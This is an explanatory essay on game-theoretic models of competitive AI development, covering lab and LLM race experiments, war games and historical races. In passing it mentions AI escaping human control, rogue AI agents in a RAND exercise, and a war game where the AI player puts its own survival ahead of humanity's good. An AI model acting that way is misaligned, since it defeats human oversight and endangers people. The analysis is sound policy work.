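The country that is behind waits if the countries are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. But if they are very hostile and it is fairly capable, it may gamble on technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely, which would reduce the shared risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit, because it assumes a smaller gap only makes it easier to overtake.

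This complicates the case for holding China back. China might wait if export controls left it hopelessly behind, but it might gamble if they left it somewhat behind and more hostile. The model doesn't show which of these describes China today.

Better safety research can also backfire in this model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country uses a cautious version of a technology with a 5% accident risk because the powerful version has a 30% risk. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 15%, the country may switch to it, tripling its accident risk. If the country would use the powerful version anyway, making it safer does reduce the risk. Safety research is therefore least likely to backfire among very hostile rivals, who are already willing to use their most dangerous technology.

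### When careless developers set the standard

Developers may not work out their best move as carefully as they do in these models. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead simulated developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. Each race has many rounds. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

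Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the prize is worth far more than any income along the way, and a developer that is always unsafe has a 60% chance of disaster. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so its expected payoff is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the safe developer gets nothing. If both are unsafe, each gets half of 0.6, or 0.3. Unsafe development spreads because it does better against either kind of rival, even though everyone would be better off if everyone were safe.

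With this speed advantage, unsafe development spreads when the disaster risk is between 33% and 78%, even though developers would do better on average if all of them were safe. Above 78%, safe development spreads without any rules. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and is also better for developers on average. At a 20% risk, for example, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each, compared with 0.5 if both are safe. Han and colleagues therefore warn that forcing everyone to be safe would do harm when the risk is below 33%.

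The warning depends on what counts as harm. In the model, welfare is the developers' average payoff, and the most a developer can lose is what it would have gained from the race. The main results for short races still hold when the racers share the disaster, but the model leaves out harm to anyone else. A 20% chance of losing a product may be a reasonable risk for reaching the market sooner. The model does not justify taking a 20% chance of human extinction, because people would lose far more than the prize.

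The length of the race also matters. In one example, the prize is worth 10,000 and developers earn 4 per round in the meantime. Over 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, so speed matters most. Over a million rounds, it averages 0.01 per round, so developers care much more about their regular income, which they lose for any round in which someone catches them being unsafe. Safe development then spreads easily, sometimes even when the risk is so low that developers would do better on average by moving faster. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years expects a short race, in which the threat of losing ordinary customers does little to restrain developers.

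Rules would help across a wider range of risks when there are more competitors, because at least one developer is more likely to be unsafe and win. In a laboratory version of the race, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Who competes with whom can matter too. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe development was much less common than when all developers were equally connected. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a minority of its members. But their simulations had at least 100 developers, so the result may not apply to a race between two countries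 or a handful of companies.

### Dividing the same resources among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how companies divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more companies, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and a catastrophe is more likely when it does.

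They also find that when there are more than a certain number of companies, all of them race, even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. A company that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company values winning safely at 10 and a catastrophe at −100, and that AGI brings a 12% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it. Even a company certain to win would expect 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100, or −3.2, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rivals will build AGI anyway, dropping out is worth −12, while staying in with a one in three chance of winning is worth about −9.1. The company would therefore stay in, even if its participation raised the risk for everyone from 12% to 14%.

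Armstrong and colleagues could not get this result, because in their model someone always builds the AI and a world without it is given no value. The newer model may explain why some AI company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, companies may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. An established company might also want rules that keep newcomers out, so asking for regulation doesn't prove that its leaders are sincere.

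In the model, giving every company more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but it doesn't always make AGI more dangerous. When there are few companies, they may use some of the extra computing power for safety. Chip limits meant to improve safety could therefore reduce it in an industry with few competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public AI project. But American companies that merged would still face China, and if fear of China drove their decisions, having fewer domestic rivals might not slow them much.

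Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies rush to release AI when being first brings a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But competition may also lead a company to wait so that it can learn from a rival's experience. Waiting makes sense when others can learn from an accident, but it offers no protection against one that kills everyone.

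### If safety does not always cost speed

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all extra safety slows a team down. In other industries, carelessness can take longer and cost more than care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies, which compete hard to be first but rarely cut safety to do it. Regulators can refuse to approve an unsafe drug, patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. AI developers face weaker versions of these pressures, and their customers struggle to judge how safe a model is.

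Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is partly plausible, because a model that doesn't follow instructions is a poor product. Carelessness can also slow a developer down, as it did when OpenAI cancelled a release in 2026.

Accident risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be much lower if the first half of total safety costs no speed, because developers need it to make a usable product. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then add 0.2 of costly safety without being overtaken, even if a follower drops all its costly precautions. The leader's safety is 0.7, so the accident risk is 30% whether e is 0.5 or 1. In the original model, the risk is 60% when e is 0.5 and 80% when e is 1.

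Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as an AI deleting their files or ignoring a request. But customers can't observe a small chance that a future model will escape human control. If preventing an escape requires extra months of testing, competition can make AI more reliable in ordinary use and still leave developers too little time to address the most serious risks.

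The assumption that teams choose only once matters too. A real leader can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment, and under some conditions both pause.

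## When competitors slow down without being forced to

Two rivals may both hold back without a regulator forcing them to, if they fear an accident enough. How much they must fear it depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose two equally matched countries each choose once between racing and taking care. If neither races, each has a 50% chance of winning and the accident risk is 5%. A country that races alone wins 90% of the time, and if both race, their chances are equal again. Enmity, e, is 0.5, so each country values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own.

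If both take care, an outcome without an accident is worth 0.75 on average, so each country expects 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. A lone racer expects 0.95 × (1 − its accident risk), as in the earlier example with a 90% chance of winning. This exceeds 0.71 only if its accident risk is below 25%. The limit would be about 47% at e = 1 and about 9% at e = 0.1.

| Accident risk if one races | Accident risk if both race | Neither races | Only one's own side races | Both race | Only the rival races | What can last |
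|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Both race |
| 30% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.39 | Both race, or neither does |
| 30% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.39 | Neither races |

With risks of 10% and 20%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both race and each ends up with 0.60, although each could have had 0.71 if neither had raced.

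With risks of 30% and 40%, a country does best by copying its rival, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Some AI company leaders say they are in this position. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

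If the risk of an accident is 30% when one country races and 60% when both do, a country does better by taking care even if its rival races. Its expected payoff is 0.39 if it takes care and 0.30 if it races too. If the risk from a lone racer stays at 30%, taking care is the better choice whenever a second racer would raise the total risk above about 49%.

The situation is more dangerous if one racer brings a 10% risk but two bring 50%. Each country then wants to be the only racer, because racing alone is worth 0.86 to it, letting the rival race alone is worth 0.50, and racing together is worth 0.38. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never stop. Calling victory "non-negotiable", as Rubio did, could help convince a rival, but if both governments say it and mean it, both will race and each will get 0.38.

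### What holding back means

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out a general version of the 25% limit for RAND. A is the value of getting AGI first, B is the value of getting it second, and x is a careful country's chance of being first when its rival speeds up. Speeding up against a careful rival pays as long as the expected cost of the extra danger is below:

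**(0.5 − x)(A − B)**

In the example above, A is 1, B is 0.5 and x is 0.1, which gives 0.2. If the harm from the danger is greater than that, two careful countries have no reason to change course, but neither do two racing countries. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country speeds up or both do, so they never get the result in the last row of the table. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more risk than one.

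In a repeated version of the model, two countries choose whether to race or take care in each round until one of them develops AGI. Both earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If AGI is a long way off, those returns matter most, and countries that earn more when both take care can sustain this by threatening to race forever if the other cheats. If AGI could arrive in the next round, the threat is a much weaker deterrent, because the cheater may win before the other country can respond.

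*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nothing can deter a country from building AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and a side that builds it alone always wins the race. An agreement not to build it can last if the chance of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from doom. This threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1% if it is 99 times the gain.

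The loss from a rival's victory doesn't appear in that formula, but in the table above a higher e makes racing more tempting. This is because holding back means different things in the two examples. Careful countries in the table still build advanced AI, so one of them still loses, whereas in the post they don't build it at all, so neither has to fear the other's victory as long as both keep their word. A country terrified of its rival may therefore find a mutual stop easier to accept than a mutual promise to be careful, provided it can check that the rival has stopped.

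The 10% figure also depends on whose gains and losses count. One reader pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. That leader's W could be as large as D, which would raise the limit back to 50%.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) added existential risk that accumulates over time to another model of the race, and found that this accumulating risk could create conditions for cooperation.

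### Racing and pacing when speeds can change

The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can each pick any speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and in institutions, rises at a fixed rate, g, that is also between 0 and 1.

A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is above the safety threshold. It can then strike at any time, and it ends both companies' profits for good. The risk at any moment stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means staying at the threshold as it rises at speed g.

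A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | What can last | Why |
|---|---|---|
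| Below 5% a year | Racing | Both companies expect to earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| 5–10% a year | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing together, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival never will |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing | Even if the rival never slows down, the leader gains by slowing down for a while |

The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both companies get when they race instead of pacing. Here that is 0.5 × (20% − 10%), or 5% a year. The upper limit is (1 − g)α, the growth a company gives up when it slows down alone, which is 0.5 × 20%, or 10%.

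Below the lower limit, both companies want to race because an agreement to slow down would make them poorer, so they are not trapped. Other people might prefer a slowdown, because the companies in this model lose only their future profits in a disaster. At a hazard of 4% a year, the probability of disaster within 20 years is 55%, but two companies that cared only about profit would still race. They would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to other people.

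Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research advanced at 90% of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 1% and 2% a year, because companies would give up little speed by waiting for it. Patient companies can also sustain pacing more easily when the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, because they give more weight to the worst dangers, which come late in a race.

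Pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up before both move forward together. If the rival never slows down, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety. In one worked example, this costs the leader about 1.5% of its expected profits. The loss is small, but it is enough to keep two companies racing if neither believes the other will slow down.

If AI is already far above the threshold, it is too late for pacing. The companies keep racing because making AI safe would take a long time and existing systems would remain dangerous throughout. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about this, waiting for better evidence of danger, as Amodei proposed in January 2026, could mean missing the period in which companies would have slowed down voluntarily.

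### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Companies often keep their best models to themselves before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a rival sees a new model only after a fixed delay. A company that cheats can race during that delay while its rival keeps pacing. If the delay is one year and safety advances at half speed, the cheater gains a lead of half a year of full-speed progress before the rival notices and starts racing too.

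An agreement can survive a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the figures above, and companies that discount future profits by 15% a year, pacing can last with a delay of up to about two and a half months if the hazard is 5.1% a year, about a year if it is 5.5%, and about six years if it is 7.5%. Above 10%, pacing can last whatever the delay. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when companies think the danger only just justifies slowing down. Both companies could still race at any delay, so openness permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

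Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could shorten the delay before rivals learn of a company's progress by revealing it before release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness sometimes raised the risk, but teams choose only once, so none can slow down in return for a rival slowing down.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can never start again, and that stopping ends the danger. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too. Both still go at least as far as a company with no active competitor would. If they learn of a stop only after a long delay, both may race until a disaster happens, because neither can count on the other to notice in time.

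Trust also matters, because each company may suspect that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. If it is weak, two sensible companies almost always stop. At levels in between, either can happen. Faster detection may then make matters worse at first, because it encourages each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

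### How much a common rule might achieve

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and a rule that binds every company. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers during the "takeoff" from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Safety research gradually makes each later stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake, and a company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

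Gan assumes much of the racing outcome. He takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's example. He also assumes that racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, that compute doubles every six months, and that the prize makes up half of what the companies can gain. Given these assumptions, he sets safety research to reduce danger just fast enough for a one-year pause at the start to cut the risk to 40%. He makes a head start just valuable enough for racing companies to choose to put 50% of their compute into capability research. A company with a one-year lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

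The other rows of the table are what the model then calculates.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
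| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

After 69 months of doubling, the companies have almost 2,900 times as much compute as they started with, so even a research share of 0.06% is more than their whole initial supply. The rule with no time limit adds more than four years to the takeoff, which would be hard to defend to anyone who believes China is a few months behind. Gan leaves foreign rivals out. The rule that adds at most a year is closer to what governments might accept, and it still cuts the risk from 75% to 47%.

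Companies in this model race for two reasons. Each wants the prize, and each ignores the two-thirds of the danger from its own speed that falls on its rivals. If speed stopped mattering for the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. But if companies first took full account of the danger they create, the risk would fall to 33%, and the contest for the prize would explain only 39% of the difference. The contest's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, it is about 65%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the average would be 44%, so the prize is the main cause only if the danger is high.

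Restraint by one company helps much less than a common rule. If one company cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

Open publication works better in theory. If all three companies published their findings about AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could also read what they published.

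The calculation has no solution for some inputs, but that doesn't mean that companies would slow down. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes racing companies choose 50% research. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so a company can reduce its exposure by moving through them faster. If the head start keeps its original value, companies facing a nine-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research. The calculation also has no solution if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because companies would then exceed 50% even without a prize for winning.

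A more basic assumption is that AI becomes safer with time. If companies learned nothing from safety research, even a common rule wouldn't slow them, since delay would only prolong the danger. Gan also counts danger only until the takeoff ends.

He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. He concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Audits could still make companies spend more on safety. If all three spent 25% of their compute on it, they would also raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall to about 54%. With the same safety spending, a common rule would cut the risk to about 4%.

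This criticism of the Accord as a speed limit is fair, but a fall from 75% to 54% is about three quarters of the reduction that the one-year common rule achieves. It is harder to know whether voluntary audits would make any company spend five times as much on safety.

The companies in Gan's model also choose their research share once and keep it, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up. This is why a voluntary promise to go slowly always fails in his model but can last in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Audits that showed companies what their rivals were building might help such a promise last, but Gan's model can't capture this benefit. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

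### Racing however large the catastrophe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals race. In its model, the first player to deploy AGI wins a prize V if the system is aligned, which has probability π. If it isn't, both players lose D. The leader must invest I to deploy, and the follower gets no share of the prize.

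- **Leading is worth** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Following is worth** −(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that π, the probability that deploying AGI causes no catastrophe, is 80%, the investment is 1, the prize is 10 and the loss from a catastrophe is 100. Leading is worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and following is worth −20, so a player deploys AGI even though it expects to lose. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the player still deploys, because leading is worth −193 and following is worth −200.

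Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players deploy even though deployment has a negative expected value. In the example, the region runs from 1.25 to about 26. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 251, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

The arithmetic is right, but following means that the rival still deploys AGI. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −13 or −20. Tan defends leaving this out by arguing that the race is already under way and a player must treat its rival's acceleration as given. He notes that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. In the opening table's terms, he compares "both race" with "only the rival races" and never considers "neither races". A government that accepts his premise should race, but that premise assumes the other side will not hold back. Rendall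 and colleagues' view that China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence is a reason to doubt the premise.

The same assumption explains why he contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In his AGI race, waiting offers no protection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead argues that the AI race closely resembles a nuclear standoff, because both sides can survive by holding back together.

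The cancellation also requires the accident risk to be the same whoever deploys. Tan shows that a player who thinks its rival is more careless has an extra reason to hurry, and that reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the rival's chance of success is only 70%, following is worth −30 in the example, while leading is still worth −13. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, because each player may believe the other is more careless. But if the rival's chance of success is 90%, following is worth −10, so the player should let the rival go first. And if two racers create more danger than one, as in the last row of the opening table, staying out can be better even when the rival won't stop.

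These assumptions lead to opposite predictions about "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable accidents. Tan expects them to change little unless they lead to new rules, because D does not affect the decision. Under the assumptions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and the figures in the earlier example, an accident could make pacing possible if it convinced companies that the hazard was 7% a year rather than 3%, though they would still have to trust each other to do it.

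Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and proposes changing the players' incentives. A regulator could require a deposit from a developer before deployment and keep it if the developer deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the leader as cautious as the two players' combined losses would justify. He concedes that nobody could afford this for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments. Sharing the prize would also help. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, the follower would need about 49% of the prize.

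He does accept that players who can reliably monitor each other may slow down for a time. A leader that knows its rival is years from AGI has time to be careful. Monitoring could have the opposite effect close to the finish line, because a country that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. This can't happen in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because the competition has no finish line and a company can always respond to cheating. If AGI gives its first owner permanent dominance, two countries might keep an agreement while AGI is years away and break it when AGI is months away, unless they had also made sure that coming second was worthwhile.

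## Evidence from experiments and from earlier races

Game theory can be used to work out when cutting safety benefits a competitor, but people may not behave as the models assume. Researchers have tested this by having people, and then AI models, play a simple AI race for points. War games give players more freedom but produce less precise evidence. Real races in science and to build the atomic bomb had higher stakes but differ from the AI race in important ways.

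### People in a laboratory race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, both chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more points in that round, whatever the rival did.

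Each race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know in advance when it would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of their earnings. Unsafe choices raised the risk of this setback. A player who was unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who was unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

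The table gives a player's expected points over nine rounds, calculated from these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 10% group, always being unsafe is better than always being safe, whether the rival is always safe or always unsafe. In the other two groups, a player limited to these two strategies does best by copying the rival, as in a trust dilemma. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. One unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected points from 59 to about 99.

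Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group after the first results surprised them.

They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose the unsafe option. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. This choice did not predict how participants played.

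The rival's last move was a much better predictor. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe rose by a factor of about 2.4. That would raise a 50% chance of being unsafe to about 70%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's opening move. Players who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival made a safe one were, if anything, more likely to make another unsafe choice when they were ahead.

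Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the extra points.

### Why the game doesn't test a shared catastrophe

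A setback in this game hurts only the player who suffers it, and the loser keeps any points it has earned. A rival's recklessness can therefore harm a player only by helping the rival win the prize. In contrast, an AI accident that killed everyone would harm the company in second place as well as the one that caused it.

Losers also earn far less than winners who avoid a setback, at most about 17 points over nine rounds compared with more than 100. On the scale used earlier, where a setback is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, e is at least 0.85. The participants were therefore in the position of bitter enemies with no common danger, which is close to the opposite of how many critics see the AI race.

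Making the catastrophe shared could make players more careful or less. A player might take more care because a second reckless player would add to the danger. Or, as in Tan's model, the player might expect the rival to be reckless anyway and decide it may as well try to win. An experiment in which either player's setback wiped out both players' earnings could help settle this. Letting some of the losers keep most of the prize would make the experiment even more useful, since that would test the effect of a low e.

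### AI models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how AI models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Models with similar averages could be following different rules. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe decisions almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people mostly failed to distinguish between the two. As with people, the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next move was its rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the two players mattered far more than the rival's last move.

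Changing the instructions could outweigh all of this. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company used such a model to help make safety decisions, the wording of the instructions might matter more than the choice of model.

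It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail for only one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a low rate of unsafe moves could still come from the word "unsafe" in the instructions rather than from weighing the risk.

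### War games

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented war game about an AI race. It usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Axios reports that losing sides sometimes turned to military action, an option that players don't have in the laboratory race.

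In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 simulation games of AI races over four years. They concluded that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

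*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times, in which participants advise the president of the United States during a crisis. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

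Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an "entente" with China. (Amodei uses the same word for a coalition of democracies against China.) Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures.

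This is roughly what the calculations in earlier sections would predict. The participants all saw the same crisis but gave different advice because they disagreed about how bad losing would be and how dangerous the technology was. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a lead in AGI would last. Predd and colleagues don't report in their main findings how many participants took each side, so the exercise is weak evidence of how a real group of officials would divide.

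*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND scenario, which starts with the accident. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise is useful practice for an emergency, but it doesn't show whether they would have slowed AI development beforehand to prevent one.

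A war game can't provide an estimate of the accident risk, a, because its designers have to set that risk themselves. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an exercise based on *AI 2027* in which he played the AI. About a dozen people played the other parts, including the American president, and one player represented everyone working on AI safety. A dice roll determined the AI's values. Adler's AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. With a luckier roll, the same decisions by the other players might have ended well.

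The designers also choose how fast AI improves, and the players know that nobody will die if they get it wrong, so 43 games are much weaker evidence than 43 real crises would be. The games are more useful for revealing options that a simple model leaves out, such as attacking the leader.

### Scientists racing to publish

Competition lowers quality in at least one scientific field, structural biology, which the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and compete to publish a structure first. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the structure. The archive also includes objective measures of quality, such as how finely the structure is resolved and how well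 it fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein used what was already known about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising structures drew more competing teams, which finished them faster but produced lower-quality results.

Hill and Stein checked whether the difficulty of studying important proteins, rather than the race, could explain the poor quality. They looked at structural genomics groups, which had public funding to map many proteins and less reason to care about publishing first. The link between a protein's importance and the quality of the work was much weaker in these groups, which suggests that the race caused a good part of the decline.

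The prize in these races is fairly modest. In a companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result usually still published it and lost only some of the citations. If that is enough to make careful people rush, the prospect of dominating the world economy could plausibly have a much stronger effect. But a poor protein structure is easy to correct, because the faults are visible in the archive and another team can measure the protein again. These races are good evidence that competition can lower the quality of work on the most important projects, but they don't show how often the result would be a catastrophe.

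### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

The builders of the first atomic bomb had to consider an accident that could kill everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a fission bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't happen, but Robert Oppenheimer still considered the question serious enough to take to Arthur Compton, who was then in charge of the research.

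In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Three years later, the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for *The American Weekly*. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

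Probably no one calculated such a figure. Bethe always maintained that the reaction was impossible, not just very unlikely. But the reported limit is remarkably low. Suppose that building the bomb raised the chance of defeating Germany by 30 percentage points. Someone who would accept a risk of at most three in a million must then think a Nazi victory about one hundred-thousandth as bad as the end of the world, so e is about 0.00001. Several people working at AI companies today put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more.

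The physicists had a great advantage over AI developers because they could compare the energy a reaction would release with the energy the hot air would lose. Even so, the best-known technical report on the question, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first test. It concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, because the losses would always exceed the gains, but called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

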